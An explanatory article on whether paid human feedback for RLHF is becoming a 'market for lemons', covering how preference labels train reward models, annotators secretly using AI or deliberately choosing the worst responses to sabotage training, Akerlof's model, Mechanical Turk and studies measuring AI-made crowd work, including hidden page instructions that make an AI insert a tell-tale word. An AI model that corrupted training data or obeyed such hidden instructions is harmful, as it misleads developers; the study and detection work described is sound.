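# The lemons problem in paid human feedback and its effect on alignment training data

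## How AI developers buy human feedback

Human feedback consists of the judgments and sample answers that people supply to help a developer train or test an AI model. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) explains that after its first round of training, on huge amounts of text, such a model tends to reproduce the patterns in that text, including harmful and biased ones. Developers therefore pay annotators to compare, write and grade answers, and train the model further on the results. Annotators can now hand that work to an AI at very little cost, and the buyer often cannot tell. This raises the question of whether paid feedback is turning into a "market for lemons", the economists' term for a market in which buyers cannot see quality, pay an average price and so lose the better sellers.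 This matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, because paid feedback is one of its main tools.

The standard technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, dates its modern form to 2017, when researchers had people compare clips of a program playing Atari games. Researchers began applying it to language models in 2019, and OpenAI credited the method when it announced ChatGPT.

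### One preference label from start to finish

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, using a method the company later reused for ChatGPT with small changes. OpenAI hired 40 contractors based on a screening test. One of the sample prompts in the paper asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career. Suppose the model writes two answers, a brisk list and a longer one with a paragraph on each idea. An annotator reads both and marks the better one, and the record of that choice is called a preference label. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, write it as (x, y₁, y₂, Z), where x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, and Z is 1 if the annotator preferred the first answer and 0 if the second. Annotators often use a five- or eight-point scale that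 runs from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, but developers commonly reduce the rating to a win or loss before training.

The developer then trains a reward model on many thousands of these labels. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward, written r(x, y). The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

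P(y₁ preferred to y₂, given x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

The chance that a person prefers the first answer is the exponential of its reward divided by the sum of the exponentials of both rewards. This chance depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance, a lead of one point gives the higher-reward answer about 73%, and a lead of two points gives it about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives high probability to the choices the annotators made.

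In the last step, the main model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues trained their reward model on comparisons for about 33,000 prompts, then ran this last step on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. A label on the career prompt therefore affects the finished model only through the reward model, and its effect extends to answers to prompts that no annotator has judged.

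*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) describes a method of the same name that does not need a separate reward model. It defines an answer's reward by how much more probable the model in training makes that answer than a fixed earlier copy does. The developer can then fit the Bradley-Terry formula to the labels directly. The method needs the same labels, and bad ones affect the model directly rather than through a reward model.

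### What developers buy, and from whom

Developers also pay annotators for work other than preference labels. Annotators write example answers for the AI to imitate; for InstructGPT, they did this for a set of about 13,000 prompts. They write rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer to a given prompt must contain, and other people or models grade answers against them. They also rate the output of finished models so that the developer can tell whether training worked. Ouyang and colleagues relied mainly on such ratings, so much the same workforce supplied both the training data and the evaluation. They also tried a separate group of annotators who had produced no training data, and this group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 at about the same rate.

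Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and criticise the replies, partly to make the chatbot less sycophantic. Anthropic, which develops Claude, confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review.

Developers usually buy feedback through vendors. Bloomberg's *The New White-Collar Gig Economy* (2025) names Mercor, Surge AI, Scale AI and Turing, which recruit bankers, lawyers, engineers and doctors for AI developers and pay some of them hundreds of dollars an hour. Mercor pays 30,000 contractors a combined total of more than $4 million a day, or roughly $130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). A reviewer, who may be another contractor, often checks the annotator's work before it reaches the buyer. Cox's *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the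 AI* (2026) describes internal documents that list more than ten thousand contractors on some OpenAI projects and include instructions for those who check the others' work.

Lambert describes a typical purchase from the buyer's side. Buyer and vendor agree on long instructions full of corner cases, and the vendor then delivers the data in weekly batches, over six weeks in an example contract worth about $500,000. The buyer uses the first batches for calibration and expects to discard a larger share of them than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. Some vendors have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Buyers also have limited time to check the data, because labels work best on answers from the model now in training or a closely related one. If a buyer sets a batch aside for a few months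 of careful checking, it may be out of date by the end.

Annotators' terms of pay vary, and the advertised rate can mislead. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, a first-hand account of writing mathematics problems, gives an advertised rate of $50 an hour, but half of the assigned tasks are reviews of other people's problems, paid at $25 an hour. Other mathematicians on the platform must approve each problem and its answer, and the writer earns nothing for the time if the AI model solves the problem quickly. These rules reward time and difficulty, which are easy to observe. They don't directly reward careful thought about which of two answers is better, which is harder to observe.

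Outsiders can see very little of this trade. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reviewed Google's published reports on its Gemini models and found no figure for the volume of human preference data, no statement of whether Google filtered it, and nothing specific on how the company trained or screened annotators. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, nobody had released an open model together with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

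### Why quality stays hidden after delivery

Buyers can judge the quality of some labels by inspecting the data. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026) separates labelling tasks that tend to be objective, such as marking the objects in an image, from feedback that tends to be subjective, such as saying which response is better or whether a text is harmful. Objective labels have a right answer that someone can look up or work out. Some feedback does too, since a program can check the solution to a mathematics problem or whether every sentence of a poem begins with the letter g, but most preference labels are subjective.

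These comparisons typically have no true label, as Liu and colleagues point out, because two careful people may prefer different answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too long. Someone who likes brisk lists and someone who likes explanations will choose different answers to the career prompt, and neither will be mistaken. The preferred answer only has to be better than the other one, and both may be wrong, so a buyer who finds a factual error in it learns almost nothing about the annotator who chose it.

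The annotator may also have had no preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of behavioural research in which people answered questions on which they held no real opinion, or made one up on the spot. When highly inconsistent annotators were removed from two RLHF datasets, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The buyer still cannot tell which version of the data is right, since an inconsistent annotator may be lazy or may be an honest person facing a hard question of values. Buyers would therefore have this difficulty even if no annotator cheated.

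Collecting many labels helps developers spot poor annotators less than one would hope, because the labels are spread across many items. Large annotation projects typically collect around three labels per item, according to Eckman and colleagues. One dissenting vote among three could be a mistake, a minority preference, or the work of someone who never read the answers. An annotator who chooses between two answers at random will still side with the majority about half the time. Poor annotators are also hard to distinguish from the background noise, which several studies cited by Liu and colleagues put above 20% in many preference datasets.

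Buyers ultimately care about the trained model, but Liu and colleagues call its performance an "aggregate, delayed, and noisy" proxy for any one annotator's effort. The developer trains on everybody's labels mixed together and then scores the model on dozens of measures. If the scores disappoint, the cause may be the labels, the instructions or the developer's own training set-up. Lambert mentions first-time buyers who see no clear gain because they were not ready to use what they had bought. The developer cannot trace a weak score to the person who skimmed the career prompt. Common practice adds to the difficulty. Eckman and colleagues describe projects that send annotators a PDF of instructions, start production at once and check quality only when collection is over.

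### Careless, AI-made and deliberately wrong work

Bad work comes in at least three kinds, which affect the data differently. Carelessness is the simplest to model. Liu and colleagues assume that when annotators take care over an item, their labels follow the real spread of people's preferences, and when they don't, their labels are random, with each answer equally likely. They attribute these lapses to tiredness or lack of expertise and do not assume bad intent. Suppose 80% of people would prefer answer A to answer B, and annotators take care over only half of their items. A then wins 65% of the labels (half of 80% plus half of 50%). Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this shrinks the gap between the two rewards from about 1.4 points to about 0.6. The buyer has paid full price for a weaker signal, but A still has the higher reward, and the buyer could make up the loss by buying more labels.

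Each deliberately wrong label does more damage than a random one. A contractor who had worked on models for various AI companies told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst response to sabotage training, and otherwise paid no attention and picked at random. If annotators reversed half of the labels in the example above, A's share would fall to 50% and the gap between the rewards would disappear. The contractor doubted that one person's sabotage made much difference when hundreds of others were rating too. That is reasonable as long as few of them do the same, but we can't tell from a single anonymous account how many do.

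AI-made work fits neither pattern. An AI's choice between two answers is not random, and it may well match what most people would say, perhaps more often than a tired annotator's choice would. This is part of its appeal to annotators. Another contractor told Cox of needing "a little boost". Mercor's contracts forbid AI-made work, and contractors on OpenAI projects have lost their jobs over it. The label carries the leanings of whatever model the annotator consulted, but the buyer counts it as one more human opinion. Ten annotators who consult the same model will tend to agree with one another, so a buyer who takes agreement as a sign of quality will think they are a good team.

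AI feedback is legitimate in itself, and developers use it openly and on a large scale. Many new teams use no human data because of the cost, Lambert writes, and nobody outside the leading companies knows the balance of human and AI labels used to train their latest models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes an open arrangement in which human annotators label a "gold" set under a strict protocol and language models produce "silver" labels, guided by the human preferences. A reward model trained only on verified human data then helps to select further examples at scale. The developer knows which labels came from a machine and can test them against the human ones.

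When annotators hide their use of AI, the developer pays human rates for machine labels and cannot separate them from the human ones. This is worst in the gold set, because if annotators there pass off an AI's verdicts as their own, the developer is checking one AI against another, with no human judgment to expose the errors the two AIs share.

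## How a market for lemons works and whether paid feedback fits it

A buyer who cannot tell careful labels from AI-made ones has to pay the same for both. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof used second-hand cars to show that when buyers cannot judge quality, a market can shrink or even empty, although buyers would gladly pay for what the sellers have. ("Lemon" is American slang for a bad car.) The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), explaining Akerlof's share of the Nobel prize in economics, called the article probably the most important single contribution to its field.

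### Akerlof's used cars

People who have owned a car for a while have a good idea of whether it is a lemon. Buyers can't tell, so good cars and lemons sell for the same price, which reflects the average quality of the cars on sale. That price is too low for owners of good cars, so they keep them. The average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and owners of the next-best cars withdraw theirs too. Akerlof compares this with bad money driving out good, but notes that buyers and sellers can presumably both recognise bad money, while only the seller can recognise a lemon.

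Akerlof also gives a numerical version, in which the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times that to a buyer. If everyone could see quality, every car could be sold to the benefit of both sides, as long as buyers had enough money. If only owners can see it and all the cars are for sale, the average quality is 1 and buyers will pay up to 1.5. At that price, the owners of the best quarter of the cars keep them, because those cars are worth more than 1.5 to them. The average quality of the rest is 0.75, for which buyers will pay only 1.125, so more owners drop out. The same problem arises at any price p, because the cars on sale have an average quality of p/2, which is worth only three-quarters of p to a buyer, so nobody buys.

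This complete collapse depends on how much more buyers value cars than owners do. If buyers valued them at twice what owners do, every owner would be willing to sell at a price of 2, the average car would be worth 2 to a buyer, and all the cars could be sold. Hidden quality harms the market most when a good product is worth only modestly more to the buyer than to the seller.

The lemons argument requires several conditions to hold at once. Sellers know more than buyers about what they are selling, and buyers can't check it before they pay. Sellers of good and bad products get the same price, which depends on average quality. The good product costs its seller more than the bad one does, and sellers of the good product can leave the market. Akerlof describes institutions that weaken one or another of these conditions, such as guarantees, brand names and professional licences. When buyer and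 seller are equally unsure about a car, they still trade at a price that reflects its expected quality, so uncertainty alone does not cause the problem.

### Careful and AI-made labels at one price

An invented example shows how the argument carries over to preference labels. Suppose a careful label is worth $3.00 to the buyer and costs the annotator $2.00 in time and effort. An AI-made label is worth $0.50 and costs $0.20. If a share q of the labels is careful, the average label is worth

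3.00q + 0.50(1 − q) = 0.50 + 2.50q dollars,

and the buyer will pay no more than that for a label it can't judge. Careful annotators need at least $2.00, which the buyer will pay only if q is 60% or more.

If 80% of labels are careful, the buyer will pay up to $2.50. At that price, a careful annotator makes $0.50 on each label and an AI user makes $2.30. If only 50% are careful, the buyer will pay at most $1.75, so careful annotators lose at least $0.25 on each label and leave. Only AI-made labels remain, and the price falls to $0.50 at most. Each careful label had been worth $1.00 more than it cost to make, and that gain disappears. Akerlof counts this lost trade as part of the cost of dishonesty, in addition to what the cheats take from their customers.

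The careful annotators in this version all have the same costs, so they all leave at once. When costs differ, the spiral is gradual. Suppose 70 careful annotators and 30 AI users each produce the same number of labels. The careful annotators' costs still average $2.00 a label, but they vary: 10 annotators need $2.40, 20 need $2.20, 20 need $2.00 and 20 need $1.60. The buyer pays the full average value each time.

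| Careful annotators | AI users | Careful share | Price | Who leaves next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 70% | $2.25 | the 10 who need $2.40 |
| 60 | 30 | 67% | $2.17 | the 20 who need $2.20 |
| 40 | 30 | 57% | $1.93 | the 20 who need $2.00 |
| 20 | 30 | 40% | $1.50 | the 20 who need $1.60 |
| 0 | 30 | 0% | $0.50 | nobody |

If all 70 had needed exactly $2.00, this market would not have collapsed, because it started above the 60% threshold. Here, losing the ten most expensive people is enough to make it collapse. They may well be the experts the buyer most wanted, since people with well-paid alternatives give up more by labelling.

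The threshold also refers to the share of labels, not of people, and AI users can work faster. If each AI user turns in five times as many labels as a careful annotator, then 30 AI users among 100 annotators produce 68% of the labels. For careful annotators to produce at least 60% of the labels, AI users would have to make up less than about 12% of the workforce. Paying by the hour or capping the number of tasks per person would reduce this effect.

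By this calculation, the market becomes safer if AI-made labels are better than the example assumes. If each is worth v, the careful share has to be at least (2.00 − v)/(3.00 − v). The threshold falls to 50% when v is $1.00 and disappears when v is $2.00, because even a batch made entirely by AI would then be worth the careful annotator's price.

That calculation leaves out that an AI developer, unlike Akerlof's car buyers, can make the lemons itself, by openly producing AI labels. If these also cost the developer $0.20 each, it gains v − 0.20 on every one. A developer that needs a fixed number of labels will pay annotators only if it gains at least as much from their work. The careful share must then be at least 1.80/(3.00 − v), a threshold that rises as AI improves.

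| Value of an AI-made label | Careful share needed if the buyer has no alternative | Careful share needed if the buyer can make AI labels for $0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 60% | 72% |
| $0.80 | 55% | 82% |
| $1.00 | 50% | 90% |
| $1.20 | 44% | 100% |

Above $1.20, the developer does better with its own AI labels even if every annotator is careful. Better AI therefore makes each act of cheating less harmful but gives the developer less reason to tolerate any cheating. The last column does not apply where the developer needs human judgment, such as for a gold set. An AI-made label may be worth nothing there, and if v were zero, the middle column's threshold would be 67%.

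### Hidden differences and hidden choices

In Akerlof's example, each car is already good or bad when it comes up for sale. Economists use the term adverse selection for the harm a buyer suffers from hidden differences between sellers that exist before the deal. The term comes from insurance, which Akerlof also discusses. As premiums rise, healthy people stop buying medical cover and those who expect to need it stay, so the insurer's customers become sicker on average. Moral hazard is harm from hidden choices that people make after the deal, such as taking less care of a car once it is insured. Akerlof mentions it only in a footnote, to distinguish it from the problem in his article.

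Unlike a car, an annotator can choose the quality of each label. Someone with real expertise and a good record can judge one pair of answers carefully and paste the next into a chatbot. In the example above, at a flat $2.50 a label, the annotator earns $0.50 by judging carefully and $2.30 by using AI. At $10.00 a label, the annotator earns $8.00 by judging carefully and $9.80 by using AI. Using AI earns $1.80 more at any flat price, so a pay rise may keep careful people from leaving, but it gives annotators a financial reason to be careful only if they could lose the better-paid job by cheating.

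Siddharth Suri, who studied online labour markets at Microsoft Research, made a similar point about an earlier generation of paid workers. According to notes of a talk in EAAMO Bridges' *Online Labor Markets II* (2017), he rejected lack of ability as the reason higher wages didn't improve the work. Workers got the same pay for a task however well they did it, so they had no incentive to do it better. They guarded their approval ratings, but that only gave them a reason to do enough for the buyer to accept the work.

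Adverse selection and moral hazard call for different remedies. Entrance tests and credentials help when the problem is who gets hired, but they do not show how someone will work months later. When the problem is workers' hidden choices, the buyer has to check the work itself and make pay or continued employment depend on the result. A buyer who treats moral hazard as adverse selection will keep replacing annotators with others who behave the same way.

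Much of the trouble with AI-made work looks like moral hazard, since almost anyone who can label carefully can also use a chatbot, but these hidden choices can also set off adverse selection. Some people refuse to cheat even when it pays, and a buyer can't see that trait in advance, just as a used-car buyer can't see a worn gearbox. When others start using AI, the average label gets worse and the buyer cuts the rate. The scrupulous annotators still bear the full $2.00 cost of each label, so the work stops being worthwhile for them first.

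### What cheap AI changes

Annotators have always been able to produce bad preference labels quickly. Clicking on one of two answers at random takes a second or two, less time than consulting a chatbot. But random clicks are easier to catch, because they fail about half of the test items with known answers that a buyer hides among the ordinary ones. An AI's choices will pass many of these tests, so the main effect of cheap AI on labels is to make bad work harder to detect.

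AI also reduces the effort needed to produce written work, such as example answers, rubrics and explanations of a choice. Before chatbots, an annotator who wanted to cheat on a page of legal reasoning had to copy it from somewhere or write something thin, and a reviewer could often tell. An AI can now write a fluent page in seconds. Cheating saves the most time on long, expert tasks, where a reviewer would also need expertise to spot a plausible error.

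*A Market for Lemons?* (Obschonka and Lévesque, 2024) describes a similar risk in academic research on entrepreneurship. Papers that use advanced AI methods can look sophisticated while containing flaws that reviewers miss. The researchers who wrote them may miss the flaws too, whereas the seller of a used car knows about the bad gearbox. An annotator who submits an AI's verdict is often in the same position as these researchers and may honestly believe the verdict is right. But the annotator does know that it came from an AI, so the information gap that matters most here is about the label's origin.

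### The dispute over Mechanical Turk

People used Akerlof's model to explain poor-quality paid work long before chatbots. Their main example was Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace that opened in 2005. Buyers, whom Amazon called requesters, posted small tasks such as labelling an image or answering a survey, and anonymous workers chose which ones to do, often for a few cents each.

Ipeirotis (2011), in *Does lack of reputation help the crowdsourcing industry?*, argued that Mechanical Turk was a market for lemons. Effective wages of a dollar an hour or less were common. Good workers could not distinguish themselves before starting a task, so a new buyer had to test everyone at the same low rate. On a yes-or-no question, a majority vote of nine workers who are each right 75% of the time is about as accurate as one worker who is right 95% of the time, so by Ipeirotis's reckoning the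 better worker should earn about nine times as much. This assumes that the nine make their mistakes independently, which they would not if they all consulted the same AI. Giberson (2011), in *An Example of Ways Poorly Constructed Markets Can Fail*, summarised the claim in Akerlof's terms, saying that a price based on average effort is too low to keep the best workers, and that both quality and price fall as they leave.

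Ipeirotis's own account differs from Akerlof's more than that summary does. In it, established buyers learned privately who the good workers were and kept them with somewhat better pay. Those workers left the open pool, where new buyers had to recruit, but stayed on the platform. That would lead to low pay and a market that is hard for new buyers to enter, as Ipeirotis described, but it would not empty the market. The pay figures in this part of the argument are also invented, and the post contains no measurements of good workers leaving or of pay falling.

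Kingsley, Gray and Suri (2015), in *Accounting for Market Frictions and Power Asymmetries in Online Labor Markets*, argued that poor work was at least partly the result of a platform design that gave buyers, called requesters, too much power. They objected to explanations that blamed the kind of worker whom low pay attracted. They drew on 317 survey responses from workers in the United States and India, 48 interviews, and a record of the tasks on offer on one day in August 2014. About 10% of requesters had posted 98–99% of the tasks. Requesters set the pay in advance, and workers could not negotiate. Requesters could also refuse to pay for work and sometimes keep it anyway. They could see a worker's approval rating, but Amazon showed workers nothing comparable about requesters.

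Workers had to find out for themselves which buyers were decent. Kingsley and colleagues posted a simple task that asked people to mark their location on a map and say how they had found the task. Just under half of the 4,856 responses came from people who had found it through an online forum rather than Amazon's own search. The researchers took this as a sign of how much unpaid searching the platform required. They argued that workers often ended up with tasks that didn't suit them as a result, and that the work suffered.

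There is good evidence that the quality of buyers was hidden too. In *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (2015), Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov had a worker take jobs from employers with differing reputations, without knowing what those reputations were. Working only for employers with good reputations yielded 40% higher wages. A worker facing an unknown employer therefore had a lemons problem too, and could reasonably respond by putting little effort into work that might never be paid for.

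Kingsley and colleagues' figures show that a few requesters dominated the market, but not that this made the work worse. They acknowledge that they could not show that requesters paid workers less than the work was worth. They also acknowledge that they had no similar platform without the imbalance to compare with, so they relied on economic theory for its effects.

The two accounts partly agree. Kingsley and colleagues point out that requesters had to post one wage per task and so could not pay good workers more, which is one of Akerlof's conditions. Both accounts also find Amazon's approval ratings inadequate. Kingsley and colleagues note that two companies reselling Mechanical Turk work had built their own systems for rating workers, presumably because Amazon's was not good enough. The accounts differ on what would help. If Ipeirotis is right, a trustworthy public record of each worker's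 quality should raise the pay of good workers, because buyers would compete for them. But if a few buyers can dictate wages, they might use the same record to choose better workers without paying more. Kingsley and colleagues therefore recommended ratings for requesters and ways to negotiate pay.

Amazon closed Mechanical Turk on September 30, 2026. It gave no reason beyond an "assessment", according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Krista Pawloski, a worker and organiser, blamed years of decline in which Amazon invested less in the platform and many workers moved to rivals. A neglected platform with better-funded competitors could have lost its workers even if buyers had known exactly what they were getting, so the closure may not be the last stage of Akerlof's spiral.

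Akerlof's car owners can always keep their cars, but some workers could not easily leave. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, describes turning to the platform in 2015 after a serious illness made it necessary to work from home, and having "no meaningful choice" about the low pay. A careful worker without alternatives may keep doing careful work at a rate that would drive others away, so the buyer gets good work for the price of bad work. This is a reason to be angry about the pay, but it also slows the spiral in which low pay drives out careful workers.

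### Telling a spiral from plain cheating

As complaints about Mechanical Turk data mounted, Gureckis (2021), in *Mechanical Turk*, asked what it means for an online labour market to "degrade in quality". Bad data alone does not show that a market is in a spiral, since it could also come from a wave of cheats or from honest workers doing unsuitable tasks. Ahler, Roush and Sood (2021) use Akerlof's term in the title of *The micro-task market for lemons*, but they began their study because of concern about a possible influx of bad actors in 2018, which can happen without a spiral.

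A lemons spiral should show three signs. Pay for the same kind of work falls as buyers come to expect less from it. Careful annotators leave faster than careless ones because the pay no longer covers their effort. Buyers cut their purchases or withdraw, though some would have paid a fair price for careful work if they could have identified it. With plain cheating, by contrast, pay can hold steady and the same annotators can stay on but put in less effort, so buyers keep paying and get less for their money.

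In Akerlof's model a higher price brings out better cars, so if paid feedback is a lemons market, higher flat pay should attract better annotators. Kingsley and colleagues cite research in which higher pay did not improve the quality of work on Mechanical Turk. This result fits hidden choices by annotators, such as how much effort to make, better than hidden differences between them. It is only weak evidence against a lemons market, though, because one buyer who pays more for one task does little to change who is on the platform.

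The evidence from Mechanical Turk is mixed on the three marks of a lemons market. Buyers did withdraw, and the notes from EAAMO Bridges give poor quality as the main reason. Workers left too, but Pawloski suggests that rival platforms drew them away and doesn't say whether the careful ones went first. Pay was low throughout, and none of these sources shows whether it fell as quality did.

Quality fell. Marshall, Goguladinne and colleagues (2023), in *Who Broke Amazon Mechanical Turk?*, ran the same survey four times and found that unusable data rose from just over 2% in 2013 to almost 90% in June 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. They did not attribute the drop to increased bad faith, so it is possible that different people were now taking the work. *The shape of and solutions to the MTurk quality crisis*, an analysis of 38 studies, instead found a recent rise in respondents who used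 rented remote servers to enter studies fraudulently and gave particularly poor answers. Such respondents can ruin a dataset even if no good workers leave, but if they stay long enough to lower what buyers will pay, they may also start a lemons spiral.

*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experimental lemons market in which the goods were AI systems. Each of 330 people made 30 decisions, either alone or by delegating to one of ten AI systems, some of which were lemons. Prices were fixed, so no spiral could develop. Participants who got no information about the systems overestimated the number of lemons when there were few, underestimated it when there were many, and learned little over time. If buyers of feedback also underestimate the number of lemons when there are many, they would keep paying the price of careful work well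 after most of it has gone, which would delay the spiral at their expense.

Paid feedback for AI developers meets some of Akerlof's conditions better than others. Quality is hard to see, careful work takes more effort than using AI, and people on the same project often get the same rate. The conditions fit less well in that developers buy repeatedly, usually through a vendor with a reputation to protect. Akerlof observed that a brand lets customers retaliate by no longer buying, and that anyone who can identify good merchandise and guarantee it can profit by doing so. A vendor could profit this way if it could reliably tell careful annotators from those who use AI. If it can't, the developer has a similar problem choosing a vendor, because it has to judge vendors by their average work.

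Vendors pay some scarce experts hundreds of dollars an hour, but this doesn't rule out a downward spiral in prices, because pay for ordinary labelling could still be falling. Detecting a spiral would require comparing what vendors pay for the same work from one year to the next. Even a clear fall would be hard to interpret. A developer that buys fewer human labels may have lost faith in its annotators, or it may have found that its own AI labels are good enough and cost a tenth as much.

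## How much AI-made work is found on crowdsourcing platforms

Whether a lemons spiral starts depends on how much of the work is bad. In the invented market described earlier, careful annotators left once AI-made labels passed 40% of the total. Since 2023, researchers have tried to measure the real share of AI-made work, mostly on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a rival platform aimed at academic research. Their estimates range from under 1% to over 80%. Much of this spread comes from differences in what the studies counted and how they counted it, so an estimate is hard to interpret without knowing the study's method.

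### What each detection method picks up

A text classifier estimates from a passage's wording how likely it is that an AI wrote it. General-purpose classifiers do poorly on short answers. When Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tested the detector GPTZero on ten summaries written by ChatGPT, it caught six. They then trained their own classifier for a single task, summarising medical abstracts. It distinguished human summaries from ChatGPT's with 99% accuracy, or 97% when the abstracts were not in its training data. This approach requires human answers from before chatbots and a new classifier for each task. The test summaries also came straight from ChatGPT, so the accuracy figures may not apply to summaries that a worker has partly rewritten or produced with another model.

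A task's web page can also record keystrokes, copying and pasting, and switches to other browser tabs. These logs show how text got into the answer box but not who composed it, since some people paste in answers they wrote themselves elsewhere. In the surveys reported in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), 30.7% of responses involved at least one copy or paste, so Xu and Malkin looked for stronger patterns. They flagged people who copied a passage of the survey and also pasted in text from outside it, and people who pasted at least once for every open-ended question. This method misses anyone who retypes a chatbot's answer. Xu and Malkin thought retyping was unlikely because it would save no time on a short survey. It could save a lot of time on a hard annotation task, where thinking takes longer than typing.

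Researchers can also ask workers whether they used AI. Self-reports can pick up uses that leave no trace in the text or the logs, such as asking a chatbot for ideas, but they depend on honesty. In a 2023 trial on Prolific, reported in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues identified 31 workers who had finished impossibly fast or had pasted in stray text from ChatGPT's interface. Only 11 of them admitted using AI. Workers who click through a survey without reading it may also say yes by accident.

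Researchers can detect some AI use by adding hidden instructions that people can't see but an AI processing the page can. These tell the AI to include an irrelevant word in its answer. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) used the word "hazelnut", and 16 of its Prolific participants (1.6%) wrote it. The word's presence is strong evidence of AI use, but its absence is little evidence against it, since the chatbot may have received only the visible question or may not have followed the instruction.

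These methods catch different people. Only 2 of the 16 who wrote "hazelnut" also had a low score on a standard bot test that rates visitors' behaviour. Rilla and colleagues found several participants who passed every check but gave identical, nonsensical answers.

### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

A detector misses some AI-made answers and flags some human ones. Researchers who know how often it does each can correct its count:

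true share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

The detection rate is the share of AI-made answers that the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of human answers that it flags. If the detector flags 35% of all answers, with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 5%, the true share of AI-made answers is (35 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 40%. Out of 1,000 answers, 400 would then be AI-made. The detector would flag 320 of those and 30 of the 600 human answers, for a total of 350, or 35%.

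The false alarm rate is the easier of the two to measure, because researchers can run the detector on answers from before ChatGPT. In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) asked OpenAI's models whether an AI had written each answer in four surveys from 2021 and three from 2023 and 2024. GPT-3.5 flagged an average of 6% of the 2021 answers, presumably all false alarms, and 31% of the later ones. GPT-4, though generally more capable, flagged 42% of the 2021 answers, which makes it nearly useless for this purpose.

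Nobody knows what share of the AI-made answers GPT-3.5 caught. The true share of AI-made answers in the later surveys was about 33% if it caught 80% of them, and about 45% if it caught 60%. The correction also requires the false alarm rate to be the same for old and new answers, and it may not be. In one of the later surveys GPT-4 flagged 32% of answers, which is below its average false alarm rate in 2021, so the formula gives a negative share. Answers in that survey averaged only 14 words, less than half the length of the older ones, and GPT-4 may raise fewer false alarms on short text.

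A detector that is good enough to estimate the share of AI-made work can still be a poor basis for accusing individual workers. If the detector with 80% detection and 5% false alarms checks 1,000 answers on a platform where 9% of work is AI-made, it flags 72 of the 90 AI-made answers and about 46 of the 910 human ones. About 39% of the flagged answers are therefore human work. Where 40% of work is AI-made, that figure is below 9%. A buyer who refuses to pay for flagged work therefore wrongly withholds pay most often on platforms where AI use is lowest, and may drive away the careful workers they want to keep.

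Requiring two separate signs of AI use reduces wrong accusations. If each sign has the same error rates and they err independently, fewer than 4% of accusations are wrong on the platform with 9% AI-made work, but more than a third of that work goes undetected. The errors may well not be independent, though, because someone who writes polished prose in a word processor and then pastes it in could set off both a text classifier and a paste log.

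### The measurements of 2023

Around 1 June 2023, half a year after ChatGPT's release, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers $1 a summary to condense medical abstracts into about 100 words. They chose the task because it is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot. It was also a task where a buyer would need human work, since the original 2019 experiment studied how information gets lost when people summarise.

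The sample contained 46 different summaries. The classifier gave 21 of them (46%) a probability above 50% of being AI-made, and 15 (33%) a probability of at least 98%. The well-known range of 33–46% reflects only the choice between these two thresholds. The small sample adds more uncertainty than that choice does, with 95% confidence intervals that together stretch from 20% to 61%.

The paste logs, which the classifier had not used, gave some support to the classifier's labels. Five workers typed their whole summary, and the classifier labelled all five summaries as human-written. Thirteen pasted summaries shared less than a tenth of their text with the original abstract, so the pasted text had probably come from somewhere else. The classifier labelled ten of them as AI-made.

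On 3 July 2023, a larger group including the same three researchers repeated the task with more than 160 workers on Prolific and estimated that 33–35% of summaries were AI-made. Three weeks later they tested whether buyers could reduce the share. They divided 720 workers at random among nine conditions, combining three kinds of request with three kinds of hurdle. The direct request was not to use AI, and the indirect one was to summarise the abstract in one's own words. One hurdle was to show the abstract as an image, so that nobody could copy its text, and the other was to disable copying and pasting. The classifier gave these estimates of AI use:

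| | No hurdle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request and an image together cut AI use from 27.6% to 15.9%. The indirect request alone had no clear effect. Each condition had only about 80 workers, so small differences between conditions may be due to chance.

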